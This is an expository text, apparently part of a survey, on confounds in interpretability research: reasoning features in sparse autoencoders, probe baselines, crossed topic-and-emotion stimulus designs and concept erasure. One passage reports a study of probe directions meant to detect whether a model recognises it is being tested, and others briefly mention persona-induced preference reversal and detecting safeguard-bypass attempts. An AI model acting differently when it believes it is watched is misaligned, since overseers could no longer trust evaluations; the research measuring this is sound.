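In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) added suspected cues to texts that lacked the concept. They studied sparse autoencoder features that other researchers might take to represent reasoning. Researchers often look for such features by finding ones that are more active on a chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem step by step, than on other text. But chains of thought also contain many phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so this comparison could just as easily select features that respond to those phrases.

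The team first selected features in the usual way. They took reasoning texts from two collections and ordinary web texts from a third, cut each text to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest strength in each text. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, which is the difference between a feature's average strength in reasoning texts and in web texts, divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They did this for 22 configurations of model, layer, reasoning collection and ranking measure.

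They then found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary texts. They tried eight ways of doing this and counted the one with the largest effect. In the 14 main configurations, between 45 and 90 percent of features responded with a d of at least 0.2, conventionally a small effect. Including the other eight configurations widens the range to 43 to 96 percent. Large effects, with a d of at least 0.8, were less common, at 23 to 66 percent in the main configurations and 1 or 2 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

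These results show that a few words are often enough to activate a supposed reasoning feature, but not that the feature represents only those words. A genuine grief feature might well respond to "bereaved" in a recipe, particularly when the test uses the feature's highest activation on any token. The team therefore needed another test, especially for features that did not respond to the inserted words.

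For this they used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features in the main configurations. The model read texts on which a feature was active and proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of text:

- Texts without reasoning that fitted the proposed pattern. These counted as counterexamples if the feature reached more than half of its highest strength on the original reasoning texts.
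- Paraphrases of reasoning texts that kept the meaning but avoided the pattern. These counted if the feature stayed below 5 percent of that highest strength.

It wrote five of each per round and stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds. One feature that had been active on plans for answering questions was also active on advice telling hikers what they "first need to" do to cross a mountain pass. Another responded to instructions for packing china because they used words like "separately" and "individually". None of the 248 features met the team's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

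### Why sparsity can favour a steady cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why an SAE might represent a phrase instead of the reasoning that accompanies it. They write the activation for a reasoning text as

h = av₁ + bg

The cue, such as the word "wait", always adds the same amount a along the direction v₁. The rest of the reasoning varies with how the writer words and organises it, so it is treated as a random vector g, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, with all k directions perpendicular to one another. The dictionary is assumed to be perfect, with one entry for each direction, and the feature strengths are those that minimise the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the strengths' absolute values.

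Because the directions are perpendicular, each strength depends only on the activation's value along its own direction. The best strength is that value moved λ/2 closer to zero, or zero if the value is already within λ/2 of zero. The cue therefore keeps a strength of a − λ/2. The values along the other directions are typically about b/√(k − 1) in size, so if k is large, most of them fall below λ/2 and are set to zero.

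For example, let a and b both be 1 and λ be 0.4. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8. If the rest of the reasoning covers four directions, the typical value along each is 0.5, and the SAE keeps about half of their total squared size. If it covers 100 directions, the typical value is 0.1 and the SAE keeps about 1 percent. The theorem gives an upper limit on the expected squared size that survives:

b²√(2/π) exp(−q²/2)/q, where q = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

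The team proves a similar result for top-k SAEs. To keep a fixed share of the scattered part, a top-k SAE needs k, the number of features that can be active at once, to grow almost in proportion to the number of directions.

In this calculation, the SAE keeps whatever is steady, and the same would be true if v₁ stood for reasoning itself. The result depends on assuming that the cue is steady and everything else about reasoning is scattered. If all reasoning texts also shared a direction of their own, the SAE would keep that too. The theorem shows how an SAE could lose a diffuse concept and keep its most common phrase, but it doesn't show that reasoning, or any emotion, is diffuse in a real model. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments and don't claim that it describes the full training of an SAE.

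### Whether the strict definition decides the result

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text, it must not respond to typical reasoning phrases in text without reasoning, and it must stay stable when a paraphrase preserves the reasoning. The second criterion excludes any feature that responds to both reasoning and its usual phrases, just as requiring no response to N would exclude the mixed score T + 0.5N. They acknowledge that such mixed features may exist, and that a model might represent reasoning across many features.

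The search for counterexamples is also demanding. With up to 50 texts of each kind, a feature that responded correctly 94 percent of the time would produce about three failures of each kind on average. But most features failed much sooner. Of the 153 features for which the team reports the number of rounds, three quarters needed no more than two. Running the same procedure on features for undisputed concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, would show whether any feature can pass.

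Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One, classed as containing no reasoning, described someone working out which car tyre needed air and how to check the correct pressure. Many people would call that reasoning. Some paraphrases turned a person's step-by-step thoughts into a brief explanation of the answer, which arguably removed part of the reasoning along with the first-person phrases. The language model that wrote the texts also gave the final verdict on each feature, so no independent judge decided what counted as reasoning.

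Other researchers judge features by their causal effect on the model. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) amplified features they had identified as reasoning features. Performance on reasoning tests rose by 2.2 percent, and the chains of thought became 20.5 percent longer. They also report evidence that the features exist only in models with reasoning abilities. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein swapped features from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a method for finding features that make certain keywords more likely, then keeping the ones that best control the model's reasoning strategy. Steering with these features could redirect models from wrong answers to right ones, and it raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

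These results could occur even if the features represented only words. As Ma and colleagues point out, a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, and the model may then recheck its work because rechecking usually follows that word in its training data. The feature would be useful for steering even if it represented nothing about reasoning. The same problem arises with a funeral direction that makes prose mournful.

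In their own small steering test, Ma and colleagues pushed three features to twice their highest normal strength. Accuracy on one multiple-choice science test fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. The first two figures are below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so steering this strong probably damaged the model's output in general.

The strict definition is therefore part of the reason no feature passed. With a looser definition, some of the 248 might count as reasoning features. But the insertion results don't depend on the definition, and they show that selecting features by contrast often finds ones that a few words can activate.

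### Cheaper checks

Edits and counterexamples take a lot of work, so researchers often rely on simpler checks. The table shows what each check can rule out. It also shows whether a direction that only detects funerals would pass the check if all the grief stories were about funerals and all the joy stories were about weddings.

| Check | What a good result rules out | Would a funeral detector pass? |
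|---|---|---|
| Control task with random labels | The probe only memorised a label for each word | Yes |
| Comparison with word counts | The frequencies of words and short phrases are enough | Yes, if it detects funerals better than word counts do |
| Comparison with text embeddings | Another model's summary of the text is enough | Yes, if it detects funerals better than the embeddings do |
| Comparison with an untrained model | The structure appears without training | Yes, if training improved the detection of funerals |
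| Unseen topics | The direction depends on the topics in the training texts | No, if the new topics contain both grief and joy |

#### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Its main example is a probe for parts of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

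On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 percent on parts of speech but also 92.8 percent on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The neural network's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about the activations than the linear probe's.

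The check can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes memorising easier.

So selectivity partly measures the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this by running a control task on an untrained model, where accuracy dropped substantially for all three kinds of probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is also unlike real language, because each word has the same label in every context. A lookup table that stores each word's label can solve it without learning any weights.

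High selectivity doesn't rule out topic as the explanation, because a probe that only detects funerals isn't memorising arbitrary labels and would also have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but that doesn't follow when the concept is confounded with topic. A more relevant control would give all stories about the same topic the same randomly chosen label. The accuracy of a probe trained on these labels, when tested on new stories about the same topics, would show how much a probe can achieve by recognising the topic alone.

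Shuffling the labels of individual texts is a weaker check. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions trained on shuffled labels was right 10.6 percent of the time, close to the 10 percent expected by chance. The check helps catch errors such as test texts leaking into the training set. But memorising a text's random label doesn't help a probe classify new texts, so the result is little evidence of what the real probe learned.

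#### Word counts and text embeddings

A word-count baseline trains a classifier on the text instead of the model's activations. The usual version, TF-IDF, counts the words, and often the word pairs, in each text and gives more weight to those that few texts contain. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets a sensible rule that a probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both this classifier and always guessing the most common answer. However, the study subtracts the strongest baseline's accuracy from the probe's accuracy at its best layer. Trying many layers gives the probe an advantage unless researchers choose the layer using separate texts.

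The word-count baseline, TF-IDF, can be surprisingly strong. In *From Encoding to Generation*, the emotion probe was 63.6 percent accurate, compared with 54.6 percent for TF-IDF. Chance accuracy was 10 percent, so word counts alone achieved about five sixths of the probe's improvement over chance. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxicity and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It did less well on sentiment, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.97 for a method that used activations, because the meaning of phrases like "not bad" depends on how the words combine.

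An overall average can hide differences between concepts. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found that probes for different reasoning steps beat text-only classifiers on average in three models. The exception was breaking a problem into parts, where a text-only classifier did slightly better because the wording was so predictable.

Researchers can make the comparison harder by choosing texts whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such requests to test probes that predicted which capabilities each request called for. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 94 percent of the time, 8 percentage points ahead of the best text-based classifier. On the misleading requests, it was 22 points ahead, so some of its success must come from more than the surface cues those classifiers use. But its accuracy fell to 60 percent,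 so misleading wording affected the probe too.

Text embeddings are a stronger baseline because they come from a separate model trained to summarise a text's meaning. A probe that beats them has probably found more than a general description of the content. If it fails to beat them, the concept may still be present in the activations, because the embeddings may represent it too.

#### Untrained models

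The comparisons of sparse autoencoders on trained and random networks showed how much structure an untrained model can pass on from the words alone. Hewitt and Liang note that earlier researchers saw a clearer difference between trained and untrained models when they gave the probe fewer examples, which leaves it less opportunity to memorise. But training teaches a model about topics as well as emotions, so a probe's better performance on a trained model doesn't show whether it is using topic or emotion.

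#### Unseen topics

Testing a probe on topics absent from its training data checks more directly whether it relies on topic. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used this test on probes that predict which tasks a model prefers. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to give each task a preference score, and sorted the tasks into 14 topics. When the training and test tasks came from the same topics, the correlation between predicted and actual preferences was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When they trained on 13 topics and tested on the remaining one, leaving out each topic in turn, the correlations fell to 0.834 and 0.872.

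The small drop suggests that most of what the probes learned was not specific to the training topics. The probes also beat a text-embedding baseline, by a wider margin on unseen topics. But the team combined the predictions for all 14 topics before calculating each correlation, so a probe that predicted only how much a model likes each topic overall could still do fairly well. Calculating correlations within each topic would be a stricter test.

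Gilg and colleagues also kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences. With its ordinary persona, Gemma's probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 higher than harmful ones. When the prompt gave the model an evil persona, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 higher. A probe trained on text embeddings of the same conversations still scored harmless tasks higher under the evil persona, though the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01. The tasks did not change, so their content alone can't explain the reversal in Gemma's probe. On true and false statements, however, the embedding probe also reversed when the prompt included an instruction to lie, so embeddings can sometimes pick up the effect of a prompt.

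A probe can score lower on new texts for several reasons. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) studied probes that estimate language learners' proficiency from their essays. Exams often set different essay topics for different levels, so a probe can use the topic to predict the level. Testing the probe on a whole held-out collection of essays lowers its score if this shortcut fails there, but doesn't stop the probe from learning the shortcut. The score could also drop because the new essays come from different kinds of learners or were graded by different standards.

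Testing a probe on held-out topics rules out topic as the explanation only if the concept varies within each topic. If all the grief stories are about funerals, holding out funerals removes every grief story from the training set. Even with several topics for each emotion, a probe could learn that illness, war and bankruptcy go with grief, then correctly label stories about an unseen topic such as prison from the topic alone. To rule this out, researchers need stories of both grief and joy about the same unseen topic.

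## Designing stimuli so that topic and concept vary independently

In ordinary text, stories about funerals involve grief far more often than joy. Researchers who want equal numbers of both usually have to write the missing stories or have a language model write them. In a crossed design, every value of the concept appears equally often with every topic. Two emotions and two topics give four combinations, or cells: grief at a funeral, joy at a funeral, grief at a wedding and joy at a wedding. The stories of Sofroniew and colleagues follow this design on a much larger scale.

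### How crossing separates the two effects

Statisticians describe the activation of a text with concept value c and topic t as a sum of five parts:

h = m + a(c) + b(t) + d(c, t) + e

Here m is the mean activation of all the texts. The concept effect a(c) is the average shift from m for grief or joy, and the topic effect b(t) is the average shift for funerals or weddings. The interaction d(c, t) is any further shift specific to one combination, for instance if grief shifts the activation differently in texts about weddings. The noise e is the rest of the individual text's activation. The concept effects average to zero over the concept's values, the topic effects over the topics, and the interactions over either one.

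In a crossed set, all topics contribute equally to the average of the grief stories, so their effects cancel and the average is m + a(grief), apart from noise. If all the grief stories are about funerals, the average is m + a(grief) + b(funeral) + d(grief, funeral), and the rest of the data can't separate these terms.

Suppose funerals shift an activation by 3 along a horizontal topic axis and weddings by −3, while grief shifts it by 1 along a vertical concept axis and joy by −1. Let the mean, the interaction and the noise be zero. If every grief story is about a funeral and every joy story is about a wedding, the texts give only two points, (3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first principal component runs through both, so it separates grief from joy perfectly, even though its cosine similarity is 0.95 with the topic axis and only 0.32 with the concept axis. A topic effect of (3, 1) with no concept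 effect would produce the same two points, and so would a concept effect of (3, 1) with no topic effect.

Crossing the stories gives four points:

| Story | Activation | After subtracting the topic's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Grief at a funeral | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Joy at a funeral | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Grief at a wedding | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Joy at a wedding | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) |

The variance is now 9 along the topic axis and 1 along the concept axis, so topic accounts for 90 percent of the total. The first principal component is the topic axis, and k-means with two clusters also sorts the stories by topic. The concept axis is the second component, so an analyst who looked only at the first would miss it. Crossing topic and concept makes it possible to separate them, but it doesn't make a method without labels find the concept first.

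The order of the components depends on the variance along each direction, not on the total variance from topic or concept. If 100 topics spread the same variance of 9 evenly over 99 directions, each direction would have about 0.09 and the concept would come first. Real topics are unlikely to spread their variance so evenly, because a broad difference such as family life versus business affects many stories at once.

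### Subtracting each topic's mean

An analyst who knows the topics can remove their effects before searching for the concept. In the example, the mean is (3, 0) for the funeral stories and (−3, 0) for the wedding stories. Subtracting each topic's mean from its stories leaves the points in the last column of the table, where all the variance comes from the concept. This step uses topic labels but no concept labels, so the search is still blind. Cluster normalisation, which Laurito and colleagues used on contrast pairs, is similar but uses clusters instead of topic labels.

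Subtracting each topic's mean also helps when the two effects are not perpendicular. Suppose that grief shifts the activation by (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), so it partly overlaps with the topic axis. Principal components must be perpendicular to one another, so the second component of the four points has a cosine similarity of only 0.77 with the concept's direction. After the subtraction, the first component matches the concept's direction exactly. A score along that direction still changes with the topic, because the concept and topic directions overlap.

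Subtracting topic means, like cluster normalisation, fails on fully confounded texts because it removes the concept along with the topic. Partial confounding is less serious. If grief and funerals go together in 90 percent of the stories, 36 percent of the concept's variance remains after the subtraction. At 99 percent, only 4 percent remains, and even modest noise could hide it.

### Shape and category in vision research

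Neuroscientists had to solve the same problem with pictures. A brain area that responds differently to animals and tools could represent either the categories or their shapes, since most animals have legs and rounded outlines. In *Dissociations and Associations between Shape and Category Representations*, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) used 54 images to separate these explanations. There was one image for each combination of six categories, such as animals, minerals and musical instruments, and nine types of shape. A round animal, for example, had a round counterpart among the minerals and another among the instruments.

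Bracci and Op de Beeck also checked that shape and category varied independently in their images. They asked 16 people to arrange the images by similarity of shape and, separately, by similarity of semantic category. The two sets of judgements were uncorrelated (r = −0.01). They then recorded the brain activity of 14 other people and measured how much the activity in each area differed between every pair of images. In the earliest visual areas, these differences matched the judgements of shape but not those of category. Several later areas matched both, and three parietal and frontal areas matched only category. With ordinary photographs, the areas that matched only shape could easily have seemed to represent category.

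Two factors can still be correlated when a design crosses them. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) used the same 54 images and a second set of 32 that crossed animals and non-animals with two groups of shapes. In the second set, people's judgements of shape and category had a correlation of 0.48. Only four people had judged these images, but the team corrected for the correlation statistically in every later comparison.

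Zeman and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on coarse visual measurements of the images. It predicted shape with 69 percent accuracy in the larger set and 87.5 percent in the smaller one. When they trained it to recognise categories from images with some shapes and tested it on images with other shapes, it did worse than chance in both sets. An equivalent check for texts would train a word-count classifier to recognise an emotion in texts on some topics and test it on texts about others. If it succeeds, some words still indicate the emotion regardless of topic.

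### Taking away the telltale words

Some researchers remove a nuisance variable instead of crossing it with the concept. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested probes for grammar on sentences like the linguist Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. Earlier probes had predicted which words in a sentence depend on which others, and many people took this as evidence that models such as BERT represent syntax. But meaning also helps to predict these links, since a reader who knows only that a sentence contains "dog", "chased" and "ball" can guess most of its structure.

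Hall Maudslay and Cotterell took English sentences with known structures and, without changing the structure, replaced many of the words with invented ones that look English and take the same endings. They trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences and tested them on the altered ones. The share of links between words that the first probe identified correctly fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across three models. With BERT, that probe still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that had only separate word vectors and word positions. With the second probe, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignored the words shrank by 53 percent, and GPT-2 fell slightly below a baseline that linked each word to its neighbour.

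The probes therefore relied partly on meaning, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that the weakness may be in the probes rather than the models. They say a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense, but they didn't have enough invented words to do this. The invented words are also unlike anything the models saw in training, and this unfamiliarity could explain some of the drop.

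*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) applied the same idea to emotion. Most earlier studies of emotion in language models had used texts with phrases such as "I was devastated", so their probes might only have detected the emotion words. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short vignettes, 12 for each of eight emotions, split evenly across three topic domains. The vignettes contain no emotion words or descriptions of feelings. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn beside a photograph. Another 96 texts covered the same domains without emotional content.

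In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, linear probes distinguished emotional vignettes from neutral ones with an AUROC of at least 0.999. Probes for the eight individual emotions had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 on the vignettes, compared with nearly 1 on 80 texts that contained emotion words. The drop was largest in the smallest models. Emotion words therefore make it easier to identify which emotion a text conveys, but the probes also work without them.

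Keeman checked the vignettes against lists of emotional, positive and negative terms and found almost no matches, but other words could still indicate the emotion. For example, "urn" is not on a list of emotion words, but it is a strong clue to grief. Given Barenholtz's results with averaged word vectors, a classifier trained on all the words in the vignettes would be a better check than a fixed list.

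Another possible explanation was that the emotional vignettes were more vivid than the neutral texts. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 vivid but neutral descriptions and scored them with the probe from one of the models. The probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional and classified none as emotional. This is good evidence against vividness. However, the descriptions covered subjects like tidal flats and the calibration of a scientific instrument, and Keeman deliberately kept out danger, urgency and relationships between people, so a probe that detected only those three things would also have passed the test.

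### Emotion across topics

Keeman used several domains for each emotion to try to rule out topic as the explanation. If the models represent grief itself, stories of grief from different domains should have more similar activations than stories of different emotions. Keeman tested this for each of the eight emotions in each of the six models, and none of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two lowest uncorrected p-values, both for grief, were 0.004 and 0.006, and the correction raised each to 0.144.

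Keeman estimates that most of these tests had only a 20 to 40 percent chance of detecting a difference of the size observed, and recommends using about three times as many vignettes. The estimate is a reasonable guide for the next experiment, but it isn't evidence that this one missed a real difference. A calculation based on small observed differences will always give low power, whether the real difference is small or zero.

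The probes could succeed even though the similarity tests failed, because a probe can pick out one direction and ignore the rest of the activation, whereas a similarity between whole activations reflects everything that varies. In four of Keeman's six models, activations clustered more by dataset (the vignettes or the texts with emotion words) than by the emotion conveyed. A method without labels would probably also find the difference between datasets first.

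The probes' high scores don't rule out topic either. Keeman scored them by cross-validation, which holds out some vignettes at a time. Unless whole domains are held out together, a probe can learn from one vignette about bereavement that an urn goes with grief, then use that to classify another. Training on two domains and testing on the third would show whether the probe works in a domain it wasn't trained on.

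Keeman's probes for the eight emotions, trained only on the vignettes, had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on the set with emotion words, which other people wrote about events they chose. This is some evidence that the probes detect more than the details of the vignettes, because a probe that relied only on those details would do much worse. However, some topics go with the same emotions in both sets, since people who write about grief also tend to write about death.

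It's also unclear whether the design is fully crossed. Keeman names the domains only for grief: bereavement, the destruction of a career and the end of a relationship. If each emotion has its own three domains, topic is nested within emotion, so each topic appears with only one emotion. A probe could then get every answer right by learning which emotion goes with each of the 24 domains.

### Pairs within a topic

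When researchers can't fill every cell, they can compare texts in pairs that share a topic. In the model above, the activation of a grief story minus that of a joy story about the same topic is

a(grief) − a(joy) + d(grief, t) − d(joy, t) + noise

The topic effect b(t) has cancelled. If the pairs cover many topics, averaging the differences also reduces the interaction and the noise.

*CG-Probes* (Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to find directions for medical risk in questions that cancer patients type into a search box. The researchers worked with text embeddings instead of internal activations, but topic causes the same problem in both. A query about liver metastases is usually more urgent than one about parking, so a probe trained on all the queries could rate urgency by recognising the topic. They grouped 79,658 Czech queries into topics and paired urgent queries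 with harmless ones on the same topic. They also put each topic entirely in either the training or the test data, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising topics.

Real searches contained very few emergencies, so a language model wrote most of the urgent queries by rewriting harmless ones. Many urgent queries still had no harmless partner. For these, the team subtracted the average of the harmless queries on the same topic or, if there were none, the average of all harmless queries. Only subtracting the average of all harmless queries leaves the topic effect in place.

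The three kinds of risk they studied differ greatly in how well the matching worked:

| Risk | Queries with a partner | Compared with the overall average | Score variance explained by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 79% | 0% | 12% |
| Psychological urgency | 54% | 5% | 22% |
| Sensitivity of the topic | 0% | 82% | 81% |

We would expect this pattern if matching removes the effect of topic, but the comparison isn't clean because sensitivity is a property of the topic itself. Any good measure of sensitivity would therefore also vary by topic, and nobody could write a sensitive and an insensitive query on exactly the same subject. Řeháček and colleagues conclude that their method can't establish whether a direction for sensitivity exists.

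They also tested the finished directions by editing queries. Changing a query's medical urgency but not its topic moved its score 3.7 times as far as paraphrasing it did. The ratio was 6.2 for psychological urgency and only 1.9 for sensitivity. On 90 real queries, the medical scores agreed with oncologists' grades about as well as they did on synthetic ones, so the medical direction probably doesn't just detect a language model's writing style. This is less certain for the most serious psychological cases, because 97 percent of the queries available for testing were synthetic.

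### The wording of the prompt

Holding the topic fixed does not control for how the experimenter words the concept. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined this using directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually obtain such a direction by averaging activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average for prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, which made 36 possible pairs, and put the same tasks in every prompt.

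The tasks had almost no effect on the directions. Two directions built from the same pair of announcements but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different pairs of announcements, the average fell to 0.375, although all the directions were meant to represent the same concept. Only 27 percent of the variance in the directions was common to all 36 pairs, and most of the rest was specific to the wording of one or the other announcement in a pair.

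The wording of the announcements can change a study's conclusions. In four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, Noël measured how well the direction from each pair of announcements separated test questions from ordinary requests, and correlated the result with model size. The correlation ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models were more aware of being tested, and each had used only one wording. Correlations over four models are bound to be unstable, but each pair gave a similar trend when Noël repeated the measurement on separate halves of the questions. Two other model families also showed both positive and negative trends.

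Format was also a confound in the questions used for scoring. The test questions were mostly multiple choice and the ordinary requests were not, so a classifier that only counted words could separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. A direction that detected only the format would have scored well without representing anything about tests.

Stimuli should vary in wording as well as content. If every grief story comes from one instruction to a language model, generating thousands more will give a very stable direction that may still be specific to that instruction. Noël estimates that comparing models fairly requires at least nine pairs of announcements, on the generous assumption that models differ as much as published results suggest. Given the differences measured among the Qwen models, no number of pairs would have reached the usual standard of reliability. The study examines this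 way of measuring models' awareness of tests and doesn't settle whether they have it.

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a smaller study posted on the forum LessWrong, compared meaning and wording in the features of sparse autoencoders. It used 241 sets of matched texts that express the same content in up to three forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The features most specific to one form of a topic were rarely the ones most specific to another form. Their average overlap was 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.18 in Gemma 2 9B, where 0 means no shared features and 1 means identical sets. Across all features, however, texts on the same topic were more similar than texts on different topics.

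The low overlap is plausible, since Ma and colleagues also found that features selected by contrast often respond to particular words. But the claim that the full set of features follows meaning is weaker, because each topic has its own forms. Mathematics comes in symbols and words, while the "Non-English" topic comes in Spanish, French and German. Several topics, including "Formal" and "Conversational", are also styles of writing. Texts on one topic could therefore resemble each other because of their wording. The post also counts a feature as active only above a threshold that its author calls somewhat arbitrary, and its summary and main text give different similarity figures for the same comparison. The author reports moderate confidence in the method, and the results are best treated as a reason to run a version that pairs every topic with every form.

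### Problems that crossing leaves

Some cells are unnatural, such as joy at a funeral or grief at a wedding. If a model represents oddness, its activations will differ between these two cells and the two ordinary ones, grief at a funeral and joy at a wedding, which is the pattern of an interaction. Subtracting each topic's mean doesn't remove this difference, because each topic has one ordinary cell and one odd one. In the example with four points, an oddness effect of 2 along a third axis would account for 80 percent of the remaining variance, so a blind method would find oddness and miss the emotion.

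Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing topics that suit several emotions, such as moving house or waiting for an exam result. They can also check for an interaction by estimating the concept's direction separately within each topic. If the directions agree, the concept has much the same effect in every topic. This check needs several texts for each combination of topic and emotion, because researchers can't tell an interaction from noise with only one.

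Other cells are impossible to fill, such as sensitive queries about subjects that aren't sensitive. Leaving them empty unbalances the design, so a topic's mean again includes part of the concept effect. It is usually better to drop the whole topic, or to accept that the texts can't separate that concept from its subject matter.

Averaging n texts in a cell divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n, so halving it takes four times as many texts. But more texts on the same topics don't show whether a result holds for other topics. An experiment with three topics and a thousand stories on each estimates three topic effects precisely but has only three examples of how topics can differ. Mueller and colleagues kept a balanced test set for their correlated concepts. A balanced test set is useful here too, with topics that weren't used in the search.

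Crossing emotion with topic also does not remove differences in style that accompany an emotion on every topic. A language model asked for sad stories may write shorter sentences and mention rain, whether the story is about a funeral or a lost job. In the equation for h, this style is part of the concept effect a(c). Using several writers, both human and machine, helps expose habits specific to one of them. Asking for joyful stories in short sentences and sad stories in long ones would directly separate sentence length from emotion.

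Crossing attributes only controls for differences somebody has noticed, and the number of cells grows quickly. Ten yes-no attributes take 1,024 cells, or more than 12,000 stories at a dozen per cell. Choosing the narrator, tense, time of day and other attributes at random for each story requires fewer stories and still keeps the attributes unrelated to the emotion on average. Researchers can't randomize the emotion of a finished story this way, because changing grief to joy means changing the words, which may introduce a confound nobody has noticed.

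## Removing a confound from the activations

Crossed stimuli require new texts, but sometimes the texts are fixed. For example, a researcher studying emotion in patients' letters can't ask the patients to write joyful letters about chemotherapy. The researcher can instead change the activations so that the topic no longer shows in them. This is called erasure, and most methods do it by removing one or more directions from activation space.

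### Projection and its cost

Suppose a researcher knows a direction u, of length 1, along which activations change with the topic. Subtracting (u·h)u from an activation h removes the part of it that lies along u. With several such directions, the researcher makes them perpendicular, puts them in the columns of a matrix U, and replaces every activation with

h′ = h − UUᵀh

After projection, the activations don't vary along any of the removed directions, so principal components, clusters and probes computed from them can't use those directions. Unlike topic-mean subtraction, projection also works on new texts without topic labels.

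The more a concept's direction overlaps with the nuisance direction, the more of it projection removes. Suppose the nuisance direction is (1, 0) and the concept direction is (0.7, 0.71), so their cosine is 0.7. Projection leaves (0, 0.71), and the squared length of the concept direction falls from 1 to 0.51, a loss of 49 percent, which is the square of the cosine. The gap between grief and joy shrinks to 71 percent of its old size, while the noise in the remaining direction stays the same. For the service and food directions in Klein's restaurant reviews, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, projection would remove between 42 and 69 percent of the squared length.

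### Finding the directions

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher trains a linear probe to predict the nuisance, projects the probe's weight vector out of the activations, and trains another probe on what remains. They repeat this until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common label. In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent after 35 rounds.

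Most of INLP's rounds may be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projected out only the difference between the two groups' means. This single step hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less, though INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations.

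Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one step can be enough to remove a nuisance. They prove that linear probes can learn nothing about the nuisance exactly when the mean activation is the same for each of its values, or equivalently when the activations have zero covariance with the nuisance labels. This means that no linear probe achieves a lower average loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss, including the usual training losses. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss is at least as high as it would be if every activation were replaced by the mean for its nuisance value. If those means are all equal, the probe would then make the same prediction for every text, so it can't do better than a constant prediction.

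LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For a nuisance with two values the formula is

h′ = h − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the two class means, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and m is their overall mean. The fraction estimates how much of the nuisance the activation contains, taking into account how the directions vary together, and LEACE subtracts that amount of δ.

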